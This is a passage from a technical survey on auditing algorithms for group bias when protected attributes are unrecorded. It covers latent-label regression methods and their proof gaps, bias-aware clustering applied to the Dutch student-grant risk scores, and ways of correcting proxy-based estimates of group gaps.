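| 7/3 | −7/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −1, −1, −1 | 8/9 |

The first row is a perfect fit. In the second, everyone has the label −1, so the regression has to fit the outcomes plus 1, which are 1, 3 and 3. Their average is 7/3. Everyone's residual is then negative, which agrees with the labels, so changing w alone or the labels alone would not reduce the loss. This solution meets all the KKT conditions checked in the proof, including the one on the multipliers, yet its loss is 8/9 instead of zero.

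The failure persists when the factor averages zero, as the theorem assumes. Here x is always 1, but adding three people with x = −1 and outcomes of 0, −2 and −2 makes x average zero. Half of the true labels are then +1, and w = 7/3 is still stationary with a loss of 8/9.

The uniqueness argument has a similar gap. It rules out other labels with the same w, but the two solutions in the table have different values of w. The theorem's claim that the true labels give the single best solution is therefore unproven. None of the three later papers that build on the method corrects this step.

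### What a good starting point can do

To solve the relaxed problem, Barik and Honorio alternate between the coefficients and the labels:

1. Set all the soft labels to zero.
2. Subtract γ times each person's label from the outcome, and run the LASSO on the result to get w.
3. Choose the best Z for this w, and read the new labels from its first column.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Z stops changing.

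Barik and Honorio use a semidefinite program for step 3, which is fairly slow to solve. By the algebra above, taking the sign of each residual gives the same labels. The procedure then becomes alternating minimisation with a known γ and a penalty, a form of the method analysts already used for mixtures of regressions.

They argue that if the procedure stops, it has found the best solution. The three-person file is a counterexample, because a run that starts at w = 7/3 stays there. The procedure as printed instead starts with all labels at zero, so its first step is an ordinary regression, which gives w = 4/3. The residuals are −4/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and their signs give the correct label for all three people. The next regression gives w = 1, and the procedure stops at the perfect fit.

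This starting point can also fail when the factors are related to group. Suppose γ is 1 and eight people have outcomes that depend on group alone, so the correct w is zero. The four people in the favoured group have outcomes of 1 and x values of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The other four have outcomes of −1 and x values of −3, −1, −1 and −1. Ordinary regression gives w = 0.5. The two people with x = 3 and x = −3 then have residuals of the wrong sign, so the procedure mislabels them. The next regression gives 0.5 again, and the procedure stops with a loss of 0.25, although w = 0 would give a loss of zero.

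If the factors and the noise are normal and unrelated to group, an error in w only adds variance to the residuals. With unlimited data and no penalty, each unit of added variance raises the average loss by at least 0.51, so the loss has no local minimum other than the true w. The theorem's conclusion about w is therefore sound in this setting, but because of the distribution of the data, not the invexity lemma.

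The auditor also needs the method least in this setting, since ordinary regression already gets w right on average. The joint method can still estimate w more precisely, because correct labels remove the group term from the noise. But if the noise does not shrink, some labels will always be wrong. If the factors are also related to group, these wrong labels bring back part of the omitted-variable bias.

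Two parts of the theorem still hold. If the noise is small enough, the true labels meet the optimality conditions, and the procedure can reach them from a good starting point. A proof that it usually reaches them would have to follow the procedure step by step from the first LASSO, because bad solutions can meet the optimality conditions too.

### Simulations with hardly any noise

Barik and Honorio tested the method on artificial data with 100, 200 or 500 factors, of which 10 were relevant. The factors were independent and normally distributed, half the people belonged to each group, and γ was 2. They repeated each test 30 times and counted the labels as recovered only if every one was right.

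As the files grew, the method found the right factors and labelled everyone correctly. When Barik and Honorio plotted success against n/log d, the curves for the three values of d lined up, which supports the claim that the required sample size grows with log d. They kept s at 10, so the tests don't check the claimed dependence on s³. A few runs with fewer than 20 people also got every label right, which Barik and Honorio attribute to the small number of labels.

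These files were extremely easy to label. The noise constant k was 0.15, so with 1,000 people the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.057. The separation γ/σ was therefore about 35, while exact recovery in a file of that size needs only about 3.7. If salaries varied by $4,000 around the prediction, a separation of 35 would mean a group gap of $280,000. Nearly all the difficulty in the simulations was in estimating w well enough, and the tests provide no evidence about files in which the groups overlap.

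Barik and Honorio also tested the method with wrong values of γ. Recovery was still perfect when the value was off by up to 25%, so they conclude that the auditor does not need to know γ exactly. The calculation for normal factors helps explain why. The labels depend only on the signs of the residuals, and with unlimited data the loss keeps its single minimum even if the auditor supplies about twice the true γ.

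That tolerance helps with labelling but not with measuring the gap. The method does not estimate the gap, so an auditor who supplies a γ that is 25% too high and then reports 2γ overstates the gap by 25%. Estimating γ afterwards from the fitted labels does not fix this, because labels made from the outcomes show a gap even where none exists. If the factors are related to group, a wrong γ also distorts w.

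### Crime rates and school grades

Barik and Honorio also applied the method to two public datasets. One records violent crime in 1,994 American communities, with 100 usable factors. The other records the final grades of 649 students in a Portuguese language course, with 39 factors after they converted categories to numbers. They scaled every factor and outcome to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

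| | Communities | Students |
|---|---|---|
| People or places labelled +1 | 816 | 420 |
| Their average outcome | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| People or places labelled −1 | 1,178 | 229 |
| Their average outcome | −0.55 | −0.42 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0265 | 0.0494 |

The main predictors of crime were the rent of cheaper housing and the shares of homes without a telephone, adults without a high-school diploma and adults with less than a ninth-grade education. The main predictors of grades were the student's school, past failures and desire to go on to higher education. Barik and Honorio conclude that the method recovered groups with bias in both datasets.

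The value of γ makes this hard to accept. Neither file records a group gap from which to estimate γ, so Barik and Honorio set it to half the range of outcomes. The assumed group gap, 2γ, is therefore as large as the difference between the most and least violent communities in the file.

Half the range of a set of numbers is never less than their standard deviation, so γ was at least 1 in both datasets. The labelled groups of communities differ by only 1.35 in average crime, and the groups of students by 0.65. The correction that Barik and Honorio suggest shifts each group by γ, which would reverse both gaps instead of closing them. For example, the average for the first group of communities would fall from 0.80 to −0.20 or lower, and the average for the second would rise from −0.55 to 0.45 or higher.

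If γ is too large, minimizing the loss also favors bad predictions. The loss is (|rᵢ| − γ)², so a community whose crime rate the regression predicts perfectly adds γ² to the total, while one whose rate it misses by exactly γ adds nothing. The total loss then falls when w moves predictions away from the outcomes.

The method's errors look very low beside those that Barik and Honorio quote from Chzhen and colleagues (2020), who tested 12 other methods on the same two datasets. Only two of the 12 had lower errors for crime. For grades, the 12 methods had errors between 3.59 and 5.62, compared with 0.0494 for this method. Barik and Honorio present their results as evidence that fairness need not reduce accuracy.

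But the comparison for grades almost certainly mixes two scales. On a standardized scale, predicting the average grade for every student gives a mean squared error of 1. A dozen serious methods are unlikely to have all had errors at least three times that large, so their errors are probably in raw grade points. The crime comparison may have the same problem, because the other methods' errors seem too low for a standardized scale. They were between 0.020 and 0.041, which would mean that the methods explained 96% to 98% of the variation in crime.

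Even on a common scale the comparison would be unfair, because the method measures its fit using labels it chose after seeing the outcomes. It moves each prediction up or down by γ, whichever brings it closer to the observed outcome. The other methods predict without that help, as this one would have to for a new student, whose label is unknown. If the factors did not help predict the label, the missing term would add at least about γ² to the squared error.

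Barik and Honorio also did not compare the labels with a recorded protected attribute. They report that the two groups of communities are clearly visible when plotted by the share of homes without a telephone and the share of adults without a diploma. If so, the labels may mostly duplicate information about poverty and schooling that is already in the file. They mention that other factors, such as income, may be involved, but maintain that the method still identifies two biased groups. However, the method divides nearly any file into two groups, so finding two is not evidence of bias.

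The published version is more careful. In its limitations section, Barik and Honorio warn that the method does not show whether the bias it finds is good or bad. They advise users to consult an expert in the field and regress the recovered label on factors the expert suggests. They do not report doing this for either dataset. They did not release their code, although they give instructions for reproducing the experiments.

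### Different equations for the two groups

In 2022, Barik and Honorio extended the approach to mixtures of regressions. This version does not need a value for γ, and the groups can differ in size. But it has no constant gap between groups, and Barik and Honorio note that the groups in this model have equal means and that there is no unfairness to correct.

The method represents each group's coefficients by a matrix and gives each person a soft label between −1 and +1 that sets the weight of each group's equation. If each group has at least on the order of s³ log² d people, where s is the number of relevant factors in that group's equation, the theorem guarantees that everyone is labeled correctly and that the estimated coefficients are close to the true ones.

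It now assumes that every person's outcome fits their own group's equation better than the other group's by at least some fixed margin, and no longer requires noise that shrinks as the sample grows. The new assumption is nearly as demanding. Suppose the difference between the two equations' predictions follows a standard normal distribution across people. Among 1,000 people, the smallest difference will typically be about 0.00125, and for that person, noise of little more than 0.0006 in the wrong direction breaks the assumption. The smallest difference tends to shrink as more people are added, so the noise has to shrink too.

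The invexity argument has the same gap as before, as an example with two people shows. Let x = 1 for both, with outcomes of 1 and −1. Group coefficients of 1 and −1 fit perfectly. But the procedure can also give both groups a coefficient of zero and leave the labels at zero, midway between the two groups. Changing a label then makes no difference because the equations are identical, and changing the equations does not improve the fit while the labels stay at zero. With equal penalties on the two groups, every dataset has a similar stationary point, which is the ordinary regression that ignores the groups.

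In the follow-up paper, Barik and colleagues designed a gradient method that uses η to choose its steps. On artificial mixtures of regressions, it lowered the loss faster than projected gradient descent, the standard method for such problems. On the 2021 problem, with files of 500 and 1,000 people, the two methods performed about equally well. They expected this, because the two methods take the same steps when w is changing slowly. Their guarantee of convergence needs a further condition, which they prove for one class of problems but do not check for the 2021 problem. The tests tracked the loss, not the accuracy of the labels.

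### Leaving out the people who do not fit

Barik and Honorio (2023), in *Outlier-robust Estimation of a Sparse Linear Model Using Invexity*, drop the assumption that a second group follows any pattern. They assume that most people follow one regression equation and that the rest are outliers, whose outcomes fit it badly but can otherwise be anything. The method picks m people who fit the equation well and estimates the coefficients from them. For an auditor, the outliers might be people to whom a firm applied different rules.

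The theorem requires every outlier to fit the true equation worse than every ordinary person, by a fixed margin in squared error. The file must also contain at least m ordinary people, with m at least of order s³ log² d. Barik and Honorio state that, under these conditions, the m people the method keeps are all ordinary and the estimated coefficients approach their true values as m grows. In their simulations, the method did better than the standard LASSO and two robust versions of it.

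If the method leaves someone out, that is only weak evidence that they were treated badly. The method keeps only m people, so if the file contains more than m ordinary people, it discards the surplus along with the outliers. Several choices of whom to keep may also be equally good.

The method can also settle on the wrong people. Suppose four people have x = 1 and outcomes of 0, 0, 10 and 11, and m is 2. Keeping the first two gives a coefficient of 0 and a perfect fit. Keeping the last two gives a coefficient of 10.5 and a total squared error of 0.5, but this solution is also stationary because the two people left out fit far worse. Barik and Honorio acknowledge that proving a problem is invex does not readily provide an algorithm for solving it, and that they know of no general algorithm for invex problems with good guarantees on speed.

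Barik and Honorio also describe a case in which even the best solution can mislead. If at least m outliers all follow the same second equation, the method may fit that equation and treat everyone else as outliers. An auditor would face this problem if a firm applied one consistent rule to a large disfavoured group. For this case, they return to the mixture of two regressions, which places much stricter demands on the noise.

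## Searching for badly treated clusters without naming a group

An auditor can also search for bias without recovering the protected attribute or choosing a particular group to test. The auditor sorts people into clusters with similar recorded features and looks for a cluster with unusually bad outcomes. A difference in outcomes between clusters can be informative because the features define the clusters, whereas splitting people by the sign of their residual would guarantee a difference.

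### How bias-aware clustering works

A standard procedure is hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC). Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021), in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, developed it for recommendation systems. The City of Amsterdam then adapted it for its own algorithms, so that civil servants would not have to name the vulnerable groups in advance, according to openresearch.amsterdam. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, extended it to features that are categories, such as type of education. Their version works as follows:

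1. Choose a bias measure, which is a number for each person that is higher when the person fares worse. It can be the size of a model's error, or 1 for people the model flags and 0 for everyone else.
2. Put everyone in one cluster.
3. Among the clusters not yet tried, take the one in which the bias measure has the largest standard deviation.
4. Split it in two by the recorded features.
5. Keep the split if both halves have at least a minimum number of people and at least one half has an average bias measure no lower than the whole cluster's. Otherwise leave the cluster whole.
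6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 up to a set number of times.

For numerical features, step 4 uses k-means, which picks two centres, assigns each person to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps. For categorical features, it uses k-modes, where a centre is made up of the most common category of each feature, and distance is the number of features on which a person differs from the centre.

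The auditor describes the worst cluster by comparing its make-up with that of the whole file. If 60% of the cluster are in vocational education and 25% of the file are, vocational education is part of the description.

The bias measure has less influence on the clusters than the method's name suggests. The comparison of averages in step 5 can never block a split, because a cluster's average always lies between the averages of its two parts, so only the minimum size can. The procedure splits clusters using only the features, and the bias measure decides only which cluster it tries next. If the auditor lets the procedure run until it has tried every cluster, as Holstege and colleagues did, that order doesn't change the final clusters. The bias measure then affects them only through the choice of minimum size. Holstege and colleagues tried four sizes and kept the one whose clusters best separated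 high and low values of the measure.

Like the feature mixtures described earlier, the search can therefore miss bad treatment that cuts across the main divisions in the features.

In a regression audit, the natural bias measure is the residual with its sign reversed, so underpaid people score high. The auditor should then cluster on columns that the regression leaves out. Ordinary regression makes the residuals uncorrelated with every factor it includes, so clustering on those factors can reveal only nonlinear effects and interactions that the equation omits.

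### Testing the clusters on fresh data

Some cluster always does worst, even if a firm treats everyone alike. Suppose a firm flags 20% of people at random and an auditor sorts 10,000 of them into ten equal clusters. The worst cluster will typically have a flag rate of about 22%. If the auditor tests each cluster against the rest at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to differ significantly.

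The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten clusters, each one is tested at 0.5%, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. But the correction accounts only for the clusters that the auditor reports, not for the other minimum sizes, features or bias measures that the auditor tried.

Holstege and colleagues therefore also split the file in two. They find the clusters in the first part, assign each person in the second part to the nearest cluster centre, and run the tests only on the second part. Chance differences in the first part are unlikely to recur in the second. An auditor who tests only the cluster that looked worst in the first part needs no Bonferroni correction, because that is a single test.

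Holstege and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with five clusters and 1,000 people. Clusters with no real difference in bias looked substantially different in the data used to find them, but not in fresh data. Even in fresh data, false alarms occurred much more than 5% of the time without the Bonferroni correction. Using fresh data and applying the correction both made real differences somewhat harder to detect.

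Even with fresh data, a test can mistake chance differences between clusters for bias. In a further simulation, Holstege and colleagues gave every cluster the same chance of a yes-or-no outcome and fitted a regression to predict it. The predictions still differed between clusters because the regression picked up chance patterns in the same features that defined the clusters. An ordinary test often reported bias, but a permutation test did not, because it shuffles the outcomes many times to estimate how much the predictions differ by chance alone.

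When an audit of an algorithm's decisions clusters people by the algorithm's own inputs, a significant difference between the clusters may show only that the algorithm uses those inputs.

### Risk scores for Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used risk scores to help decide which recipients' addresses to check. According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, lawyers told journalists in 2023 that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in disputes over these checks had a migration background. DUO then hired the foundation to investigate.

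DUO calculated the score by assigning points for age and distance from the parents' address, sometimes adjusting them for how long the student had lived away, and multiplying the total by a factor for type of education. The factor was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. A 23-year-old living 3 km from their parents started with 55 points. In vocational education their final score was 66 or 61, which made them high risk, but it was only 55 in higher professional education and 44 at university.

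Holstege and colleagues (AAAI, 2026) applied HBAC to the 214,599 students who received grants in 2014 and had a known risk category. They used the same three features as DUO and measured bias by whether the formula labelled a student high risk. They held out 20% of the students for testing.

They then compared the clusters with figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The office counted the students of each origin for every combination of education, age and distance, without revealing any individual's origin. Students have a non-European background in these figures if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

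| Main features of the cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, more aged 15–18 or 25–50, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

In the test data, the formula labelled 49.5% of the worst cluster high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else. The 2019 file, mostly vocational students, produced two clusters. In its test data, the formula labelled 46% of the worse cluster and 17% of the other high risk. The difference is 29 points, which the paper misprints as 22. About 36% of students in the worse cluster had a non-European background, compared with 14% in the other.

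The search returned clusters that differed greatly in origin without using any data on origin. But the formula computed the labels from the same three features, so the tiny p-values add little. Anyone who read the formula would have known that it scored vocational students and those living near their parents more harshly. Statistics Netherlands supplied the new information, that these students more often had a non-European background.

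### What the clusters missed

The gap between clusters can differ from the gap between groups. Excluding students whose risk was unknown, the counts in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) show that the formula labelled about 37% of students with a non-European background high risk in 2014, compared with 16% of other students. This gap of 21 percentage points is smaller than the 35-point gap between the worst cluster and the rest. Most students in the worst cluster had a Dutch or other European background, and only about a third of the students with a non-European background were in it.

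An auditor who knew only the figures in the table could apply the weighted estimator to the three clusters and would get a gap of about 10 points. This is half the true gap because, within each cluster, students with a non-European background more often had the combinations that the formula scored highest. The full table of combinations would give a much better estimate, since the label is nearly the same for everyone with the same combination.

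The largest disparity arose after the formula had assigned risk labels, when DUO's staff chose whom to check. Among students labelled high risk in 2014, they selected about 11.5% of those with a non-European background and 2.3% of the others. Over the whole process, according to Algorithm Audit, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be checked, but only 2.0 times as likely to be labelled high risk. They were also three times as likely to have a home visit that found nothing wrong.

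The foundation found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, and it did not establish the cause. The working instructions, which excluded student houses from visits, are one possible cause. HBAC could not reveal any of this because it used the formula's label as the bias measure. Running it again with selection for a check as the measure might have revealed some of it.

Holstege and colleagues also left out 34,050 students from 2014 whose risk was unknown, usually because DUO had no address for their parents. About 38% of them had a non-European background, compared with 19% of the students in the clusters. In 2019, leaving such students out reversed the gap. Among all recipients, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be labelled high-risk. Among students with a known risk, the rates were 48% for students with a non-European background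 and 34% for the rest, based on Algorithm Audit's counts.

The description of the worst cluster can also point to the wrong features. Students aged 25 to 50 were overrepresented in it, yet the formula gave older students fewer points. Older students more often had a non-European background, so the age rule made the gap smaller.

The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run on the same 214,599 students, with a minimum cluster size of 25,000, Algorithm Audit's worst cluster contained 27,196 students, all in the higher levels of vocational education. That cluster excludes the lower levels, where 63% of students had a non-European background and the formula's education factor was highest.

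Neither run could show whether the formula was wrong more often about one group than another. DUO knew the true living situation of only the few students it had checked, and Algorithm Audit judged the random samples too small to compare misuse between groups.

### What the government did

DUO switched to random checks in June 2023, after the journalists' questions, and the government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024. Algorithm Audit published its first clusters in May 2024, the same month Statistics Netherlands delivered the origin data, so the clustering did not prompt the government's response.

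In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. In the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's letter *Studiefinanciering* (2026), the education minister also accepts that the state is liable for damages. About 10,000 students who had to pay will be offered €2,000 plus interest, and about 12,000 who only had a home visit will be offered €500. The minister expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. Some of the money will go to students who did break the rules, because the government treats all the evidence against them as unlawfully obtained.

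Refunds began in September 2025. DUO is also working on a new risk model, but the ministry's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that DUO lacks enough clean data from past checks to validate one. Those checks concentrated on people the old process selected, so their results are a poor guide to everyone else.

### Searching for a model's errors

Related methods look for clusters in which a model makes many mistakes. Krishnakumar and colleagues describe one for image recognition in *UDIS* (2021). They represent each image by the numbers a neural network computes just before its final output. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variation. The merges form a tree, and Krishnakumar and colleagues found that each division from the top down tended to separate a high-accuracy cluster from a low-accuracy one.

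*PEBAM*, by Wilms, Sileno and Haned, clusters people into profiles, which are combinations of feature values. Its premise is that bias in decisions can depend on these combinations as well as on protected attributes.

An error search measures a gap in accuracy between clusters, which is different from a gap in outcomes between protected groups. It also requires the right answer for each case, which DUO had for few students. In a salary audit, if past salaries were unfair, a model that predicts them perfectly makes no errors, so an error search will find nothing.

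### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach trains a model to perform as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Holstege and colleagues cite Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) and Lahoti and colleagues (2020) as examples.

A simple version of this approach assumes that every group of concern makes up at least a fifth of the file. Even without group labels, we then know that no such group's average error can exceed the average among the fifth of people with the largest errors. If ten people have errors of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5 and 7, the two largest average 6, so no group of two or more can average above 6. Training the model to lower that figure therefore lowers the limit for every such group at once.

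The limit is often far above any real group's average error, because the people with the largest errors may have nothing in common and be badly predicted only by chance. Training can then focus on noise instead of a badly served group.

This kind of training can reduce a disparity in errors, but it does not allow the auditor to measure that disparity or estimate either group's average outcome. Holstege and colleagues add that the resulting models do not always satisfy measures that compare groups directly.

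### Whether a badly treated cluster matters

Vocational students who live near their parents are not a protected group under European discrimination law. Any formula that ranks people by their features will treat some cluster worst, and there may be a good reason for the difference. Even if the cluster contains many members of a protected group, European law allows the disadvantage when the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination.

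Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that DUO's profiling discriminated by socio-economic status as well as by race. On that view, singling out vocational students may be wrong even without a link to ethnicity, and the cluster is closer to a finding of discrimination than to a lead for further investigation.

Holstege and colleagues defend the clusters as a way for human experts to decide where to look. This is partly persuasive, because an auditor who can't collect everyone's ethnicity may be able to ask a statistics office about three clusters. That would reveal less about individuals than the 341 breakdowns by origin that Algorithm Audit requested for 2014. The clusters would be more useful for auditing a secret model with hundreds of inputs than for DUO's formula, which an auditor could read.

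But the answers for three clusters would not measure the gap in high-risk labels. With only the figures in the table, Kallus and colleagues' bounds would put that gap anywhere from about −25 to 87 points, so the auditor would still need finer data, such as the full table of combinations.

The defence also covers only the clusters that a search returns. Holstege and colleagues set minimum cluster sizes of at least 5,000 students for 2014, so the search could not isolate a smaller group. A search can also miss a large group if its members are spread across clusters. In the salary example, suppose the disfavoured group makes up 60% of one cluster and 40% of another of equal size. The true gap of $4,000 then produces a difference of only $800 between the clusters. The auditor would need about 500 recruits for that difference to be two standard errors from zero, compared with 16 if group membership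 were recorded.

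## Checking inferred groups against real labels

An auditor who knows the true group of even a few hundred people can measure how often the proxy labels are wrong, check whether the errors are related to the outcome, and correct the estimated gap. The true labels may come from a survey or from a match with a public register such as a voter file.

### Correcting the gap

In the earlier file, 19% of people are labelled by proxy as members of a group. The auditor measures a pay gap of 7.3 between them and everyone else, with a standard error of 0.5. A random sample of 1,000 people then state their group, and their answers show that the proxy labels are correct for 150 of the 190 people labelled as members and 760 of the other 810. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to pay, the attenuation formula shows that the proxy labels retain 73% of the true gap, so the corrected gap is 7.3/0.73, or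 10.

The measured gap has a 95% interval of 6.3 to 8.3. Dividing both ends by 0.73 gives 8.7 to 11.3, but this is too narrow because the 73% is also an estimate. The relative errors combine roughly as follows:

(standard error of corrected gap / 10)² = (0.5 / 7.3)² + (standard error of retained share / 0.73)²

| People who state their group | 95% interval for the share retained | 95% interval for the corrected gap |
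|---|---|---|
| Everyone (share known exactly) | 73% | 8.7 to 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 67% to 79% | 8.4 to 11.6 |
| 200 | 59% to 86% | 7.7 to 12.3 |
| 100 | 54% to 92% | 7.1 to 12.9 |

With small samples the real interval is lopsided, running from 7.9 (7.3 divided by 92%) to 13.5 (7.3 divided by 54%). Most of the uncertainty comes from the few people the proxies label as members, about 38 in a sample of 200. An auditor who instead interviews 100 people with each proxy label still does 200 interviews but gets a narrower interval, from 8.2 to 11.8.

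Dividing by 0.73 is wrong if the mistakes are related to pay, and an auditor can use the true labels to test for this. In the earlier example of such mistakes, the members the proxies missed earned 96 on average and those they found earned 88. If pay has a standard deviation of 10 within each set, that difference is almost five standard errors from zero in a sample of 1,000, but only about 1.5 in a sample of 100. Finding no relationship in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

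If the proxy's mistakes are related to pay, the auditor can calculate the gap twice among the people who stated their group, once with the proxy labels and once with the true labels. In that example the proxy labels give 11.3 and the true labels give 10, so the auditor subtracts 1.3 from the proxy gap in the whole file. With 200 true labels, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 1.5. The proxies help only a little here, since comparing the 40 members with the 160 non-members without them would give a standard error of about 1.9.

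These checks require a random sample, which people who volunteer their race do not form. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have volunteered theirs. Among those volunteers, 34.6% of White members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles. Estimates for a random sample of all US members were 23.3% and 21.9%, which suggests that senior people are more likely to answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that when LinkedIn tried to adjust for who answers, the adjusted figures gave the correct direction of bias but did not reliably give its size.

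### Ranges that use a few true labels

The tax-audit study described earlier used voter records to show that the true gap lay between two biased estimates. Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, extend this method to other measures of fairness, such as the false positive rate. An auditor who has group probabilities for everyone and true labels for a few people proceeds as follows:

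1. Choose the people and the outcome to compare. For the false positive rate of a model that predicts voting, these are the people who did not vote, and whether the model predicted that they would.
2. Among the people with true labels, check whether the outcome is related to true group at a given group probability, and to group probability within a true group.
3. If both relationships have the same sign, calculate the weighted estimate and the regression on probabilities for the whole file.
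4. Add a margin for random error at each end, and report the range between them.

The method assumes that people with and without true labels come from the same population, and that the probabilities are calibrated among the people compared. The second assumption can fail even if BISG is right on average for all adults, because it could still be wrong for those who did not vote.

A small sample may get the sign of a relationship wrong if the relationship is close to zero. That usually does little harm, because the corresponding estimate is then almost unbiased.

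Elzayn and colleagues tested the ranges on models that predicted turnout in six southern states, using 150,000 voters per state and the true race of 1,500 of them. The ranges contained the true gap between Black and other voters once they allowed for random error, and almost always showed its direction. They were 3.8 times narrower on average than the ranges of Kallus and colleagues, which typically ran from about −50 to 50 points. They were 1.7 times narrower than Kallus and colleagues' ranges on COMPAS, with true race for half of 1,226 defendants.

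This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the older ranges do not use the true labels. By these figures, the new ranges for voters were about 25 points wide. If a quarter of the 1,500 voters were Black, comparing predicted turnout among them would give a 95% interval no more than about 12 points wide. The method is more useful when the people with true labels are unrepresentative and the auditor trusts their data only for the signs, as in the tax study.

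The evidence is stronger for the paper's other half, on training fairer models. Elzayn and colleagues look for the most accurate model that keeps the regression estimate of the gap below a chosen limit. They also require both relationships to have the same sign among the people with true labels, so that the regression estimate is an upper bound on the gap. They solve the problem once with both signs positive and once with both negative, and keep the more accurate model.

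On the Florida data, where an unrestricted model had gaps of 21 to 29 points depending on the measure, the method met its target in all 12 settings tested. Training only on people with true labels met the target in none of them, and two earlier methods together met it once. On COMPAS, the method met 34 of 36 targets. Its accuracy was often similar to the other methods', though sometimes lower. The theory guarantees only that a model drawn at random from the training steps meets the limit approximately and on average, whereas the experiments used the model from the best step.

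In simulations with 50 features, even 10,000 true labels were too few to meet the target without the group probabilities. Estimating one gap takes far fewer labels than training a complicated model to close it.

### Counting a group without identifying its members

An auditor can calculate a group's acceptance rate from three numbers: the overall acceptance rate and the group's shares of accepted and of rejected people. Estimating such shares is called quantification. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) apply it to audits in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*.

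Suppose a bank accepts 500 applicants and rejects 500. From a sample with true labels, the auditor knows that the proxies label 75% of members and 5% of non-members as members. They label 12% of the accepted applicants and 26% of the rejected ones as members. If a share s of a set of people are members, the share labelled as members is 0.75s + 0.05(1 − s), so

s = (share labelled − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05)

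After the correction, members make up 10% of the accepted applicants (50 people) and 30% of the rejected ones (150 people). The bank therefore accepted 25% of members and 56% of non-members, a gap of 31 points. Without the correction, the proxy labels would give a gap of 23 points. The auditor does not learn which of the applicants labelled as members are mislabelled.

Fabris and colleagues estimate the two error rates separately for accepted and rejected people, so their method works even if the labelling mistakes are related to the decision. It also works if the group is more or less common in the sample than in the file, provided the error rates are the same in both. Dividing by 73% doesn't work in that case, because that percentage depends on how common the group is.

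They tested several versions on three public datasets, producing over 700,000 estimates. The simplest version counts proxy labels and is in effect the threshold estimator. Another adds up group probabilities and is in effect the weighted estimator. PACC applies the correction above to probabilities instead of labels. SLD uses the EM algorithm. It rescales everyone's probabilities to fit the current estimate of the group's share, re-estimates the share from the rescaled probabilities, and repeats. The table shows the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points.

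| Dataset and attribute | Counting labels | Adding probabilities | PACC | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group's share differs between sample and file** | | | | |
| Adult (income), sex | 38.2 | 29.9 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 54.1 | 33.7 | 25.2 | 16.9 |
| Taiwanese credit cards, sex | 34.5 | 32.5 | 25.9 | 19.0 |
| **Group's share is the same** | | | | |
| Adult, sex | 12.0 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
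| COMPAS, race | 35.3 | 3.0 | 26.5 | 13.5 |
| Taiwanese credit cards, sex | 17.7 | 1.6 | 29.9 | 5.3 |

SLD did best when the shares differed, and Fabris and colleagues recommend it. But its errors on COMPAS and the credit-card data would be too large for most audits. The test was severe because it varied the group's share of accepted or rejected people from 0 to 100%.

When the file and the sample had the same group shares, adding up probabilities did best, but the proxies contributed almost nothing. Assuming that the file's shares exactly matched the sample's gave errors of 1.3, 2.9 and 1.6 points.

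PACC was unreliable with few true labels because it divides by the difference between two estimated error rates. When that difference is small, a slight mistake in estimating it greatly changes the result. In one test with 1,000 true labels, a simpler version of the correction sometimes estimated a gap of 100 points in the wrong direction, when the true gap was about 30. Fabris and colleagues left confidence intervals for these methods to future work.

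A method can estimate a group's total well without labelling individuals well. When the group's share changed a lot, PACC still estimated it well on the Adult data, although the underlying classifier sometimes labelled individuals worse than chance. This offers limited privacy, because the same classifier labels people as accurately as before in a file that resembles the sample, and anyone who has it can use it to do so.

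### Keeping the labels away from the auditor

Dividing the data so that nobody holds names, groups and outcomes together gives stronger protection. One way is to use a trusted third party, such as the statistics office in the Dutch student-grant audit. Airbnb uses an outside partner to measure whether hosts accept guests of different perceived races equally often. Meta worked with the survey company YouGov to ask users about race away from its own platform, with encryption to protect the answers.

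LinkedIn divides the data between two of its own teams. The testing team holds group probabilities, and the product team holds the results of the AI system under test. In the 2024 design by Badrinarayanan and colleagues, a measurement runs as follows:

1. The testing team calculates BISG probabilities and combines them with members' own answers, after randomly changing some of the answers.
2. Each team encrypts its member numbers, and the other team encrypts them again. The order of encryption makes no difference, so the same member gets the same code in both files, and the testing team can match the files without reading the member numbers.
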